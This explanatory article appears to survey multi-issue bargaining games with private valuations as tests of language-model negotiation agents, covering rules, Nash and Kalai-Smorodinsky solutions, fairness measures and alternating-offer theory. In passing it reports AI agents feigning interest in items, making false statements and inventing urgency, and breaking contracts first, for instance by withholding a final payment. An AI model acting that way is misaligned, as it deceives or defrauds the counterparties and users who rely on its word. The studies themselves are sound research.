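# Multi-issue bargaining games with private valuations as tests of AI negotiation agents

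## The game, its rules and why researchers use it

In multi-issue bargaining, the parties settle several matters in one agreement, rather than a single matter such as the price of a used car. In a version now common in artificial intelligence research, two players divide a small pool of items, such as books, hats and balls, that both can see. Each player knows what every type of item is worth to itself but not what it is worth to the other. These hidden values are called private valuations. The players take turns proposing a division until one of them accepts, one of them leaves or time runs out. Psychologists and business schools ran games like this with people long before computer scientists tried them on AI agents, which are now mostly large language models, the text-producing systems behind chatbots.

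A good player has to find a division that suits both sides and also get a large share for itself, and these goals can conflict. For example, suppose players A and B are dividing a pool of 3 books, 2 hats and 1 ball. To A, a book is worth 1 point, a hat 3 and the ball 1. To B, a book is worth 2 points, a hat 1 and the ball 2. The whole pool is worth 10 points to each player.

Someone who knew nothing of these values would probably split each type as evenly as possible. Suppose A takes one book, one hat and the ball, and B takes two books and one hat. A has 1 + 3 + 1 = 5 points and B has 4 + 1 = 5. Both would do better if A took the two hats and B took everything else, which would give A 6 points and B 8. They gain because each item goes to the player who values it more. Negotiation researchers call this kind of exchange logrolling.

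Neither player can see the better deal directly. A does not know that B cares little about hats, and B has a reason to hide this, because a player who admits this can hardly ask for much in return for the hats.

An allocation divides the whole pool between A and B. A can take 0 to 3 books, 0 to 2 hats, and 0 or 1 ball, so there are only 4 × 3 × 2 = 24 possible allocations. Each cell below gives A's points and then B's.

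| Books to A | No hats, no ball | 1 hat, no ball | 2 hats, no ball | No hats, ball | 1 hat, ball | 2 hats, ball |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0, 10 | 3, 9 | 6, 8 | 1, 8 | 4, 7 | 7, 6 |
| 1 | 1, 8 | 4, 7 | 7, 6 | 2, 6 | 5, 5 | 8, 4 |
| 2 | 2, 6 | 5, 5 | 8, 4 | 3, 4 | 6, 3 | 9, 2 |
| 3 | 3, 4 | 6, 3 | 9, 2 | 4, 2 | 7, 1 | 10, 0 |

The two players' combined score ranges from 6 points, when A takes all the books and the ball, to 14, when A takes only the hats. Only three of the 24 allocations give both players more than 5 points.

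### The rules

In *Measuring Competition and Cooperation in LLM Bargaining* (2025), Smithline, Mascioli and colleagues studied language models using a fairly full version of the game. Chance first sets the quantity of each kind of item in the pool and draws each player's value per unit of each kind. Each player also has an outside option, which it gets if there is no deal. Negotiation teachers call this the BATNA (best alternative to a negotiated agreement), and in real life it might be a second buyer or another job offer. Both players know the pool, but each knows only its own values and outside option, which together are called its type.

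The players then alternate, and the one whose turn it is has three moves to choose from:

- OFFER proposes an allocation of the whole pool. If the pool holds qₖ units of type k and the proposer asks for xₖ of them, the other player would get the remaining qₖ − xₖ.
- ACCEPT takes the offer that the other player has just made and closes the deal. The player who opens the game cannot use it, because there is nothing yet to accept.
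- WALK breaks off the negotiation, and both players fall back on their outside options.

If the players reach the round limit without a deal, they also get their outside options. A deal in round t pays a player

γ^(t−1) × (v₁x₁ + v₂x₂ + … ),

where vₖ is the player's value for one unit of type k, xₖ is the number of units it receives, and γ is the discount factor, the share of its value that a deal keeps when it is delayed by one round. (On this way of counting, a deal in the first round keeps its full value.) Suppose γ is 0.9 and the players need three rounds to find the deal that gives A the hats. Its 6 and 8 points have shrunk to 4.86 and 6.48. A would have done slightly better with the even split in round one, and B would still have done worse.

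A player's surplus is the value a deal gives it beyond its outside option. If B could get 6 points elsewhere, the even split would be worth less to B than walking away, and the deal that gives B 8 points would give it a surplus of only 2.

Much of the literature uses a simpler game. The best-known variant is "Deal or No Deal", which Lewis, Yarats and colleagues devised in *Deal or No Deal?* (2017) for conversation between people and machines. *Combining Deep Reinforcement Learning and Search with Generative Models* (Li, Lanctot and colleagues, 2023) states it as a pure game of alternating offers in which each player has five turns. Delay does not reduce scores, so γ is 1 in the notation above, and both players score zero if they fail to agree, so the outside options are 0.

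Li and Wellman's *A Meta-Game Evaluation Framework for Deep Multiagent Reinforcement Learning* (2024) restores time pressure to the game. Their version has three adjustable parameters: the round limit, the discount factor and the probability that the game ends by chance after any given round. One of their two settings allows 30 rounds, with a discount factor of 0.935 and a one-in-eight chance of ending after each round. Ten rounds of delay therefore cut a deal's value by about half, even if the game lasts that long. The other setting allows ten rounds, with no discounting and no chance of an early end. Li and Wellman remark that this second setting comes close to an ultimatum game, because the deadline is the only pressure to settle.

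Some versions of the game let players chat freely, while others let them exchange only offers. Requiring every offer to cover the whole pool is also a convention. Gratch, DeVault and colleagues noted in *Negotiation as a Challenge Problem for Virtual Humans* (2015) that automated agents usually trade complete offers, while people often discuss a few issues at a time and have to learn how to combine them into packages.

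### Neighbouring games

Studies of AI negotiation use several games with similar descriptions, and results from one do not necessarily hold for another. In the ultimatum game, one player proposes how to split a sum of money, and the other can accept or reject the proposal but cannot make a counter-offer. If the second player rejects it, both get nothing. Both players value a dollar equally, so every split has the same total value and no trade can make both better off. Gratch and colleagues describe multi-issue bargaining as a generalisation of the ultimatum game.

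Haggling over a price allows counter-offers, but the parties still negotiate only one issue. In the 2024 study *LLMs at the Bargaining Table*, the outcome is whether they close a deal and at what price. Private information matters there too, since neither side knows the other's limit. But between the least the seller would take and the most the buyer would pay, each dollar one side gains comes from the other.

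*Your Agent Acts Differently When You're Around* (Pan, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) tested eight language models in seven negotiation games played on behalf of a user. The agent either had only a written description of the user's wishes or could consult a simulated user during the game. Having a user to consult raised payouts by about 36% in haggling over a single good and by about 26% in splitting $100. The change was −0.7% in "Deal or No Deal" and 1.0% in CaSiNo, where two campers divide food, water and firewood, and neither differed reliably from zero. Testing only the single-issue games would therefore have given a very different picture of what a user adds. Pan and colleagues point out that "Deal or No Deal" and CaSiNo are both multi-issue games with private valuations, where the agent must find trades that help both sides as well as bargain hard. This explanation is plausible but unproven,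 because the games also differ in other ways.

Policy negotiations resemble the game less closely. The parties choose a level for each issue, such as an emissions cap or a budget line, and the choice binds all of them, whereas a hat that goes to A does not go to B. Formally, dividing items is a special case of choosing levels. Each type of item is an issue, and the number of units A receives is its level. In the example, the books have four possible levels (zero to three), the hats have three and the ball has two.

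Adding players changes the game more than varying its form does. Li and colleagues also used a three-player game called Colored Trails, in which two proposers each offer to trade coloured chips with one responder, who may accept one offer or neither. The proposers compete to have their offers accepted, which doesn't happen in a two-player game. *Scaling Laws for Strategic Interactions*, presented at the machine-learning conference ICML in 2026, ran language models through item allocation, treaty bargaining and participatory budgeting, with up to ten agents per game. Differences in the agents' capability disrupted treaty bargaining less than they did the other two games.

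### Where the game comes from

The multi-issue bargaining task predates its use in AI. DeVault, Mell and Gratch (2015), in *Toward Natural Turn-Taking in a Virtual Human Negotiation Agent*, trace it to work by Kelley and Schenitzki in 1972. The 2015 version asked two people to divide the contents of a storage locker holding three crates of records, two lamps and a painting, the same 3-2-1 pool as in the example. Each person received a private table of payoffs. In the "convergent" condition, one side cared most about records and the other about lamps, so a good trade was possible. In the "divergent" condition, both wanted the same things, except that the painting was worth a little to one side and nothing to the other.

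Players exchanged their points for tickets in a lottery with a $100 prize. A pair that had not agreed after fifteen minutes still received a few tickets, as many as one of their favourite items would have earned, so this early version already had an outside option worth more than zero. DeVault and colleagues recorded 89 pairs of people bargaining face to face. They also recorded another 30 people bargaining with an animated character whose words and gestures were controlled by two hidden operators. They used the bargaining to get people talking so that they could study the timing of conversation, including pauses and interruptions.

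Lewis and colleagues adapted the task for training neural networks. They replaced the records, lamps and painting with books, hats and balls, five to seven items in all. They drew each player's values at random under three conditions: the pool is worth 10 points in total to each player, every type of item is worth something to at least one player, and at least one type is worth something to both. A's and B's values in the example meet all three.

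The third condition means that the players can never both score 10, because one of them must go without a unit that both value. The conditions do not guarantee that the players can gain by trading, because two players with identical valuations also satisfy them, and their scores then add up to 10 under every allocation. Because the total is fixed and values in this data set are whole numbers, player A in the example can work out before the first offer that B must have one of only 14 possible valuations.

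Crowdworkers on Amazon Mechanical Turk then played the game by typing to each other in ordinary English. When one player marked the negotiation as finished, each separately entered the deal they thought they had made, and both scored zero if the entries differed. They could also give up after ten turns, in which case both scored zero. This produced 5,808 dialogues over 2,236 different combinations of pool and values, with an average length of between six and seven turns. Pairs agreed in 80.1% of the dialogues, and the average score was 6.0 out of 10. In about 77% of the solutions, no change could have helped one player without hurting the other.

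These figures are often treated as typical of human play, but they may partly reflect how the workers were paid. A worker earned 15 cents for a dialogue and 5 cents more for a maximal score, which gave little reward for a decent deal that fell short of the maximum. Li and colleagues later paid people for every point. Of their 483 games between two humans, who took turns proposing divisions, all but one ended in a deal, and players averaged 6.93 points. The two studies differed in too many ways to attribute the different results to pay alone, but human performance in this game evidently depends a good deal on the experimental setup.

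Lewis and colleagues used the dialogues to train agents that talked and bargained, some of which learned to feign interest in items they did not value. Other researchers kept the pools of items but removed the dialogue. OpenSpiel's *Available games*, the catalogue of an open software library for research on game-playing agents, has separate entries for "Bargaining", with hidden valuations over a pool, and "Negotiation", in which agents with different utilities allocate resources. The copy of the catalogue in the project's code repository credits "Bargaining" to Lewis and colleagues and to DeVault and colleagues. Li and colleagues drew their games from a file of 6,796 instances that Lewis and colleagues had published, as did Li and Wellman. The file contains many more combinations than the human players had discussed in the dialogues.

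Language models have been tested in these games without special training for them. Smithline and colleagues (2025) entered nine variants alongside a trained agent and some simple scripted ones, and found that the best balance of welfare and fairness came from OpenAI's models. *Strategic Tradeoffs Between Humans and AI in Multi-Agent Bargaining* (2025) studied 216 people, language-model agents and purpose-built statistical agents trading coloured chips under private valuations. That game is closely related to the pool game, but each player starts out owning chips, whereas in the pool game nobody owns anything until there is a deal.

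Studies had grown larger by 2026. *Scaling Laws for Strategic Interactions* covers more than 5,000 games and over 30 models, and Pan and colleagues ran 11,200 negotiations across their seven games. In Softmax's public league, *Negotiation Games*, a port of the OpenSpiel version, entrants write only a prompt, and the language model Claude follows it to bargain over the books, hats and balls. Players may attach a short message to an offer, but only the offer is binding.

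### The case for the game

Many researchers study how AI agents compete and cooperate by having them divide imaginary items, such as hats. The case for this method depends on five separate premises, some stronger than others.

Payoffs can be calculated exactly because the experimenter assigns each player's values. Lewis and colleagues gave this as a reason for studying negotiation, which demands complex language and reasoning while "success is easy to measure", and Pan and colleagues gave much the same reason nine years later. However, a single game does not measure an agent's ability exactly, because results depend on the draw and the opponent. Li and Wellman simulated 20,000 games for every pairing of trained players to get a stable average. Scores also reflect only the deal, not how the players reached it. Pan and colleagues had another language model read the transcripts for false statements,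 invented urgency and similar conduct, and found that such conduct had no correlation with payouts, so the scores alone would not have revealed it.

The players' interests partly conflict and partly agree, which sets the game apart from older tests of machine play. In a two-player game such as chess or Go, one side's gain is the other's loss, and Li and Wellman note that distance from a Nash equilibrium (a set of strategies from which no player can gain by changing only its own) may be a sufficient measure of performance in such games. In a team game, the team's score is enough. Dividing the pool requires both competition and cooperation, and an agent could be good at one and poor at the other.

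The balance between competition and joint gain depends on the game's parameters. Gratch and colleagues see this as a large part of the game's appeal, because a few parameters can produce many bargaining situations, from plainly competitive ones to those in which both sides can win. But an average over random draws therefore mixes quite different situations. In the worked example, the best allocation yields 4 more points in total than the even split. If B had A's values, the two would yield the same total, and an agent that missed every opportunity for trade would look no worse than a skilled one.

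A designer can easily draw a new pool of items and new valuations, and so test agents on instances they have never seen. This matters for language models, which may have read any published example. Lewis and colleagues held back 252 combinations for testing. The supply of instances is large but finite, because pools hold at most seven items and values are small whole numbers. An experimenter who samples from the published file of 6,796 instances also loses some of the advantage of using unseen ones. New instances are still the same kind of problem, so an agent that has learnt the general pattern of these games will find it in every draw.

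Researchers can list every possible allocation in the game, which nobody can do for a real merger or divorce. The number of allocations is (q₁ + 1)(q₂ + 1)(q₃ + 1), where each q is the quantity of one item type. For the pools used by Lewis and colleagues, this comes to between 16 and 36 if every type is present. An observer who knows both players' valuations can then calculate exactly how far any deal falls short of the best ones available. Gratch and colleagues plotted all 24 possible agreements for their antique shop scenario.

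Players can reach an allocation in many different ways. A player must base each decision on everything it has seen so far, and each distinct situation it can face is an information state. Li and colleagues estimate that "Deal or No Deal" has about 13 trillion information states for the player who moves first and about 570 billion for the second. For their ten-round version, Li and Wellman estimate on the order of a hundred billion for each player, a number that grows exponentially with the number of rounds.

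Bargaining theory gives researchers reference points for judging outcomes. It defines efficient and balanced deals, and with only a few dozen possible allocations, a researcher can check any result against those definitions. However, *Strategic Tradeoffs Between Humans and AI in Multi-Agent Bargaining* cites a theorem by Myerson and Satterthwaite that when each side has private information, no bargaining procedure can both secure efficient deals and give the players an incentive to be truthful. Theory is less helpful for judging conduct during the game. It defines equilibrium play, but these games are too large to work through in full, so researchers have to approximate the equilibrium from simulated play among whatever agents they have.

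## What makes a division efficient or fair

An allocation is Pareto-efficient if no other allocation gives one player more without giving the other less. The efficient allocations make up the Pareto frontier. An observer who knows both players' values can see that ten of the 24 allocations in the example are efficient. They produce seven pairs of scores, with A's points first: (0, 10), (3, 9), (6, 8), (7, 6), (8, 4), (9, 2) and (10, 0). Three of these pairs can arise in two ways because a book and the ball are each worth 1 point to A and 2 to B.

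In each of the other 14 allocations, A holds a book or the ball while B holds a hat, and swapping them would gain A 2 points and B 1. In the even split, for example, A has a book, a hat and the ball. If A trades the book for B's hat, the scores rise from (5, 5) to (7, 6). This puts the players on the frontier, because B has no hats left and no further trade can help both of them. If A then gives B the ball, they move along the frontier to (6, 8). Like any move along the frontier, this helps one player, here B, at the other's expense.

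### Why several items create value that one price cannot

When a buyer and a seller haggle over a price, every deal between their limits is on the frontier. They can lose value by failing to agree or by taking too long, but not through their choice of price. When players divide several items, they can differ in how much they value one item relative to another. Moving a hat from B to A takes 1 point from B and gives A 3, and moving a book the other way takes 1 point from A and gives B 2. Logrolling means making trades that use these differences. If both players valued all the items in the same proportions, no such trades would exist, and all 24 allocations would be efficient.

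The Harvard Program on Negotiation's *Value Creation in Negotiation* recommends leaving every issue open until the end. It gives the example of a customer and a supplier who fix the unit price first and can then no longer trade small concessions on price for large gains on delivery, contract length or dispute handling. Full-pool offers prevent this because players cannot settle the hats before the books when each offer must cover all the items.

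According to the Harvard Program on Negotiation, logrolling requires a negotiator to know the other side's priorities as well as its own, but in the pool game the other side's priorities are hidden. People often miss such trades outside the laboratory too. The decision theorist Howard Raiffa wrote in 1982 that disputants often settle on one agreement when another would have suited all of them better.

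### Nash's solution

Efficiency is a weak requirement, since giving the whole pool to either A or B is efficient. To single out one point on the frontier, bargaining theorists add further conditions, and the best-known set comes from Nash's *The Bargaining Problem* (1950). Nash worked out what two rational people should each expect to gain if they have equal bargaining skill and know each other's preferences completely. An observer who knows both players' preferences can therefore calculate his solution, but players with private valuations usually cannot.

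The solution has to satisfy four conditions:

- Scale: the units in which a player's satisfaction is measured, and the zero point, make no difference to the agreement.
- Efficiency: there is no available agreement that both players would prefer.
- Symmetry: if the two players' positions are interchangeable, they gain equally.
- Independence: if the players would choose some agreement from a large set of possibilities, they would still choose it from a smaller set that contains it.

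Nash proved that only one rule meets all four. It selects the agreement that maximises

(u_A − d_A) × (u_B − d_B),

where u is a player's payoff from the deal and d is its outside option, so that each bracket is a player's surplus. Deals that leave either player below its outside option do not count.

Suppose A's outside option is worth 4 points and B's is worth 3. Only three outcomes on the frontier give both players more than their outside options. The table compares these outcomes with the even split and shows what happens when A's outside option rises to 5.

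| Deal (A, B) | Surpluses, options 4 and 3 | Product | Surpluses, options 5 and 3 | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5, 5 | 1, 2 | 2 | 0, 2 | 0 |
| 6, 8 | 2, 5 | 10 | 1, 5 | 5 |
| 7, 6 | 3, 3 | 9 | 2, 3 | 6 |
| 8, 4 | 4, 1 | 4 | 3, 1 | 3 |

The solution is (6, 8) in the first case and (7, 6) in the second. A's better alternative earns it the ball, although A never uses the alternative. (In some models of alternating offers, an outside option too poor to be worth taking has no such effect.)

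The proof begins by choosing units for each player's surplus so that the product-maximising point becomes (1, 1). No available point can then have surpluses that add up to more than 2. If one did, a lottery that gave it a small probability and (1, 1) the rest would have a product above 1, which contradicts the choice of (1, 1) as the maximum. All the available points therefore fit inside a large square that is symmetrical between the players and has one side along the line where the surpluses add up to 2. If every point in the square were available, (1, 1) would be the only choice that satisfies efficiency and symmetry. By independence, removing the unavailable points leaves that choice unchanged, and by the scale condition the same outcome is chosen in the players' original units.

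Nash's argument relies on lotteries, which most versions of the pool game do not allow. If A and B could agree to a lottery, the solution with outside options of 4 for A and 3 for B would give them (6, 8) with probability three quarters and (7, 6) with probability one quarter, for expected scores of 6.25 and 7.5. Raising A's option to 5 would move the expected scores to 6.75 and 6.5. With whole items, the same change makes A's score jump from 6 to 7. At an option of exactly 4.5 the two deals tie, which cannot happen in Nash's setting. Nash's full proof therefore does not cover the product rule when it is applied to a pool of whole items. The rule still picks an efficient deal, but a small difference in outside options can change the scores a lot or not at all.

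Nash's own example resembles the pool game. Bill owns a book, a whip, a ball, a bat and a box, Jack owns a pen, a toy, a knife and a hat, and they can barter but have no money. In the solution, Bill gives Jack everything except the box and receives everything except the hat. Bill gains 12 and Jack gains 5 on the numbers Nash assigned, but Nash describes the two scales as arbitrary, so the larger number doesn't mean that Bill did better. When the bargainers have money, and each values it in proportion to the amount, the solution gives them equal profits.

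Kalai and Smorodinsky (1975), in *Other Solutions to Nash's Bargaining Problem*, showed that changing one of the four conditions leads to a different unique answer. They dropped independence because they thought the deals a player gives up should affect what it can claim. Instead, they required that if a player's possibilities improve at every level of the other's payoff, that player should not end up with less. Their solution gives each player the same fraction of the most it could have gained. With options of 4 and 3, A could gain at most 4 points and B at most 5. The deal (6, 8) gives A half of its maximum and B all of it, while (7, 6) gives them 75% and 60%. No whole-item deal makes the fractions equal, but (7, 6) comes closest, so the two theories lead to different deals for the same pool. A score based on distance from "the fair deal" therefore depends on which theory the experimenter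 has chosen.

### The measures in use

Testbeds for AI agents mostly report simpler quantities, which an experimenter can compute for any deal and average over many games.

Total payoff is the sum of the two players' points. Nash welfare is the geometric mean of their points, √(u_A × u_B), which is high only when the total is large and split fairly evenly. Experimenters can also apply it to the players' surpluses over their no-deal payoffs, as √((u_A − d_A) × (u_B − d_B)). The deal that maximises this version is the one Nash's product rule selects.

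The remaining measures concern envy. A player envies the other if it would rather have the other's items than its own, and a division is envy-free if neither player does. With two players and additive values, this is the same as each player receiving at least half of what the whole pool is worth to it, or 5 points in the example. Because items can't be split, an envy-free division is often impossible, as when the pool is a single ball that both players want. Researchers also use a weaker standard, envy-freeness up to one item (EF1), which allows a player to envy the other as long as removing one item from the other's share would end the envy.

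| Deal (A, B) | Total | Nash welfare, payoffs | Nash welfare, surplus (options 4 and 3) | Envy-free | EF1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5, 5 | 10 | 5.00 | 1.41 | yes | yes |
| 6, 8 | 14 | 6.93 | 3.16 | yes | yes |
| 7, 6 | 13 | 6.48 | 3.00 | yes | yes |
| 8, 4 | 12 | 5.66 | 2.00 | no | yes |
| 9, 2 | 11 | 4.24 | none (B would walk away) | no | no |

In the deal (8, 4), B values its own items at 4 points and A's at 6, so B envies A. Removing one of A's books, or the ball if A has it, would lower B's valuation of A's share to 4, so the deal is envy-free up to one item (EF1). Of the 24 allocations, five are envy-free and nine satisfy EF1.

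The even split passes both tests of envy but wastes 4 of the 14 points that the players could have had. An agent that always proposed an even split would do well on envy but miss nearly every trade. Total payoff, in contrast, doesn't reflect how the points are distributed. It is 10 for both the even split and the allocation that gives A everything, so the other measures are needed to distinguish them. Studies therefore need to report efficiency and distribution separately. In *Scaling Laws for Strategic Interactions*, for instance, more capable agents increased the joint gains and also took more of the surplus from weaker partners. Total payoff alone would have shown only the increase in joint gains.

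Outside options also affect what a score means. If A and B get 4 and 3 points without a deal, their Nash welfare on payoffs is 3.46, so an agent that never made a deal would still score something. On surplus it would score zero, which is more sensible for a test of negotiation. But two negative surpluses multiply to a positive number, so a deal that harms both players can look like a success unless the experimenter sets losses to zero. Envy-freeness doesn't depend on outside options, so the even split counts as envy-free even when B has a better offer elsewhere.

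### Adding one player's points to the other's

Adding A's and B's points together is meaningful only if a point to A is comparable to a point to B, for example because the experimenter pays both players the same amount of money per point. Otherwise the numbers show each player's priorities, and their overall size may be an arbitrary result of how the experimenter generated them.

Suppose A's values were three times as large: 3 for a book, 9 for a hat and 3 for the ball. A would still rank the items in the same order and make the same trades. But every item would now be worth more to A than to B, so giving A the whole pool would produce the highest combined total, 30, compared with 26 if A took only the hats.

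Lewis and colleagues' rule that the pool is worth 10 points to each player removes this problem of scale. A score of 6 then means 60% of the most that either player could have received. This is a convention for comparing players, and it does not establish that equal scores bring equal benefit. The division with the highest total can also still be unbalanced. Suppose A has its original values and B values a book at 0, a hat at 4 and the ball at 2, so that the pool is still worth 10 to each. The highest total is 13, reached when A gets the books for 3 points and B gets everything else for 10. A would still envy B if one hat were removed from B's share, so the deal fails EF1. If B gives A one hat, both players score 6. The total falls by a point, and Nash welfare rises from 5.48 to 6.

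If a testbed draws each player's values at random without fixing their total, the pool may be worth 30 points to one player and 10 to the other. This avoids a drawback of fixed totals, which give each player a clue about the other's values. But the average combined score then mostly reflects the players who happened to draw high values, and agents can raise it by letting those players take more of the pool.

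Nash's solution avoids the problem because it multiplies the players' gains. Tripling all of A's values, together with its outside option, triples the product for every deal, so the same deal still has the highest product. *On the Fairness of Normalized p-Means for Allocating Goods and Chores*, a 2024 paper on rules for fair division, identifies this scale invariance as a key reason why maximising Nash welfare produces fair allocations when maximising other kinds of average does not. Rescaling does not affect envy-freeness either, because each player uses only its own values to compare the two sets of items. But when an experimenter averages Nash welfare over many games, those with larger values count for more unless the experimenter first puts every game on a common scale.

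Caragiannis and colleagues proved in 2019 that when a player's value for a set of items is the sum of the items' values, any allocation that maximises Nash welfare, the product of payoffs, is efficient and envy-free up to one item (EF1). *A Characterization of Maximum Nash Welfare for Indivisible Goods* (2022) shows that among rules that apply a fixed function to each player's payoff and maximise the sum, only the logarithm, which is equivalent to maximising the product, guarantees EF1 in every case. Maximising the plain sum of payoffs therefore does not. *Characterizing Maximum Nash Welfare* (2026) extends the result by showing that no other rule of this kind can guarantee envy-freeness even up to some larger fixed number of items.

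These theorems are a good reason to prefer Nash welfare to total payoff as a measure, but their guarantees are limited. They apply only to the allocation with the highest product, so an agent whose deals merely score well on average has no guarantee of EF1. They also concern payoffs rather than surpluses. If A had an outside option of 8 and B had none, the product of surpluses would be highest at (9, 2), which fails EF1 badly. Whether that deal is unfair depends on whether a strong alternative entitles A to a larger share, which is not a mathematical question.

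### Contracts between language models

Researchers can also compare deals with a frontier outside the pool game, but it takes much more work. In *Evaluating Rational Contracting in Natural Language*, Sajja, Zimmermann and colleagues (2026) had language models negotiate catering contracts in ordinary prose. A customer with a budget of $200 wanted regular deliveries of pizza, pasta and soup over eleven weeks, and a caterer had to buy the ingredients. The customer's valuations and the caterer's information about its supplies were private. Both payoffs were in dollars, which are easier to add up than arbitrary points.

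The study used six environments, two with no randomness and four in which ingredient prices varied, deliveries fell short and food spoiled, to a low or high degree. Claude Opus 5, Gemini 3.6 Flash and GPT-5.6-Sol each played both roles, and all nine pairings negotiated three times in each environment. Of the 162 negotiations, 159 ended in a contract. Gemini 3.6 Flash also translated each contract into prices, quantities and payments. A manual check found all 159 translations accurate, although four contracts contained inconsistent arithmetic. A program then calculated what each side could expect to earn if each kept to the terms as long as the other did.

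Sajja and colleagues drew the frontier by fixing a minimum payoff for one party, looking for the contract that was best for the other, and repeating this for different minimums. In the two environments without chance, they could list all the possibilities, so those frontiers are exact, as in the pool game. The frontiers for the other four environments are based on samples of contracts.

Several pairings reached outcomes on or close to the exact frontiers. Results were much worse in the two environments where chance played a large part. In the harder of these, where the customer also valued the food less and the caterer had less capital, only three of the nine pairings reached contracts that on average left both sides at least as well off as no deal. Seven did in the other, and all nine did in the remaining four environments. Of the individual contracts, 15.1% left at least one side worse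 off than no deal. The models had also often passed over a better offer earlier in the negotiation. Depending on the model, this happened in up to 27.8% of agreements when it played the customer and in 13.7% to 31.5% when it played the caterer.

The frontier assumes that both sides reveal everything they know, so even a good negotiator can fall short of it. For a more realistic standard, the study included a simple scripted negotiator that kept its information private and lowered its demands as the deadline approached. The language models tended to do worse than the script, and the gap widened as uncertainty grew. The comparison somewhat favours the script, because its curve shows the best contracts from many runs with different settings, while each point for the models is an average of three negotiations. Even so, the script found contracts that benefited both sides in the environments where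 the models often did not, so hidden information alone cannot explain the models' failures.

A catering contract has to be carried out after the players agree, whereas a hat changes hands immediately. In a separate test, Sajja and colleagues gave the models 180 ready-made contracts and a scripted partner that kept to each contract as long as they did. The models broke the contract first in 16% to 90% of games, depending on the model and the role. GPT-5.6-Sol had the highest rate when it played the customer, typically withholding the last payment once all the food had arrived. Telling the models not to break contracts first, or giving them incentives such as repeated dealings, reduced the range to 2.8–13.1% but also lowered their earnings.

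## Alternating offers, deadlines and outside options

Nash's solution identifies a deal without describing how two players would reach it. Models of alternating offers describe that process, and their outcomes depend on rules that Nash left out, such as who proposes last and whether a player can leave. The basic models assume that both players know all the values. This is not true in the pool game, but the assumption makes it possible to study the effects of the rules separately from those of hidden information.

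### A fixed number of offers

Suppose players 1 and 2 are dividing one unit of something perfectly divisible, such as money. Player 1 proposes first. Each rejection passes the turn to the other player and multiplies the value of any later deal by a discount factor δ. If the last offer is rejected, both players get nothing.

The economist Ingolf Ståhl analysed games of this kind in 1972 using backward induction. This means working out what a player would do at the final decision, using that to work out the decision before it, and continuing back to the start.

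Suppose the discount factor δ is 0.9. If only one offer is possible, player 2 must choose between that offer and nothing, so player 1 can keep the whole unit, or nearly all of it. If two offers are possible, player 2 makes the last one and would keep the whole unit in the second round. That is worth 0.9 in the first round, so player 1 has to offer 0.9 and keeps 0.1.

With three possible offers, a rejection by player 2 would make it the opener of a game with two offers left, and the opener of that game keeps 0.10. That is worth 0.09 in the first round, so player 1 offers 0.09 and keeps 0.91. If sₙ is the opener's share when n offers remain, then

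sₙ = 1 − δ × sₙ₋₁, which gives sₙ = (1 − (−δ)ⁿ) / (1 + δ).

The table shows player 1's share for three discount factors.

| Possible offers | Last proposer | δ = 0.82 | δ = 0.9 | δ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | player 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | player 2 | 0.18 | 0.10 | 0 |
| 3 | player 1 | 0.85 | 0.91 | 1 |
| 4 | player 2 | 0.30 | 0.18 | 0 |
| 5 | player 1 | 0.75 | 0.84 | 1 |
| 10 | player 2 | 0.47 | 0.34 | 0 |
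| 11 | player 1 | 0.61 | 0.69 | 1 |
| 30 | player 2 | 0.55 | 0.50 | 0 |
| unlimited | nobody | 0.55 | 0.53 | no single answer |

When δ is below 1, the players agree on the first offer, because waiting would reduce the value left to divide. The later rounds never take place, but they determine the split, because each player compares the current offer with what it could get by refusing.

### Unlimited offers

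Rubinstein (1982), in *Perfect Equilibrium in a Bargaining Model*, removed the deadline, so there is no final round to reason back from. Nash equilibrium alone does not narrow down the split, because any split can be an equilibrium if each player insists on it and refuses anything less. But some of these refusals are empty threats. Suppose player 2 insists on 0.6, player 1 offers 0.58, and each round of delay reduces the value of a payoff by 10%. Waiting a round for 0.6 is then worth only 0.54, so player 2 should accept 0.58. Rubinstein therefore required subgame perfection, meaning that each player's plan must still be its best choice from every point the game could reach.

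After a rejection, the players face the same game with their roles swapped. If the opener's share is x, the responder can reject and get x one round later, which is worth δx now. So x = 1 − δx, and

x = 1 / (1 + δ),

or about 0.53 when δ is 0.9.

This shows that the split is consistent, but not that it is the only one. To prove that, Rasmusen (2001) recommends Shaked and Sutton's proof, which is easier than Rubinstein's own. Let M be the most that an opener could get in any subgame-perfect equilibrium, and m the least. A responder that rejects an offer can get at most M a round later, so it accepts anything above δM now, and the opener is sure of at least 1 − δM. The responder also never accepts less than δm, so the opener gets at most 1 − δm. The gap between M and m is therefore at most δ times itself, and since δ is below 1, the gap must be zero and the split is unique.

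If the players have different discount factors, δ₁ for the opener and δ₂ for the responder, the opener gets (1 − δ₂) / (1 − δ₁δ₂). An opener with a factor of 0.9 facing a responder with 0.8 gets 0.71, and with the factors swapped the opener gets 0.36. The form of the loss from delay matters even more. Rubinstein also considered players who lose a fixed amount each round. If the opener loses 0.01 per round and the responder loses 0.02, the opener gets everything, but with the losses swapped the opener gets only 0.01. A test that subtracted a fixed amount from agents' payoffs each round would therefore have a very different equilibrium from one that shrank the prize by a percentage.

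As δ approaches 1, the opener's advantage disappears and each player gets half, which is the Nash solution when no deal pays both players zero. The link also holds for other frontiers, as long as the possible payoffs form a continuous, outward-bulging curve. Suppose player 1 always proposes payoffs (a, b) and player 2 always proposes (a′, b′). Each offers the other just enough to prevent a rejection, so b = δb′ and a′ = δa. Then

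a × b = a × δb′ = δa × b′ = a′ × b′,

so the two proposals have the same Nash product. The frontier point with the highest product lies between them, and they close in on it as δ approaches 1.

### Deadlines in tests of AI agents

Few tests run long enough for Rubinstein's result to be a good approximation. With a discount factor of 0.9, player 1 should get 84% of the surplus if five offers are possible but 18% if only four are, so the order of play can easily matter more than how well the agents negotiate.

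The relevant offer is the last one that the other player still has a turn to accept. Under the rules of Smithline and colleagues, player 1 makes that offer. If the same agent were always player 1, the test would partly measure the effect of the role. Many tests swap roles, which removes this bias from the average, but the outcomes of individual games may still reflect the order of play.

Without discounting or outside options, the game can reduce to an ultimatum. *Schedule, Rank, Profile*, a benchmark from November 2026, has agents divide books, hats and basketballs. They get the full value of their items if they reach a deal before the turn limit, and both get zero otherwise. The player with the last effective offer loses nothing by rejecting every earlier one. It can then offer almost nothing, because the other player's only alternative is zero. Both players can foresee this, so the earlier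 rounds give the weaker player no leverage. This is why the last column of the table switches between 1 and 0 however long the game is.

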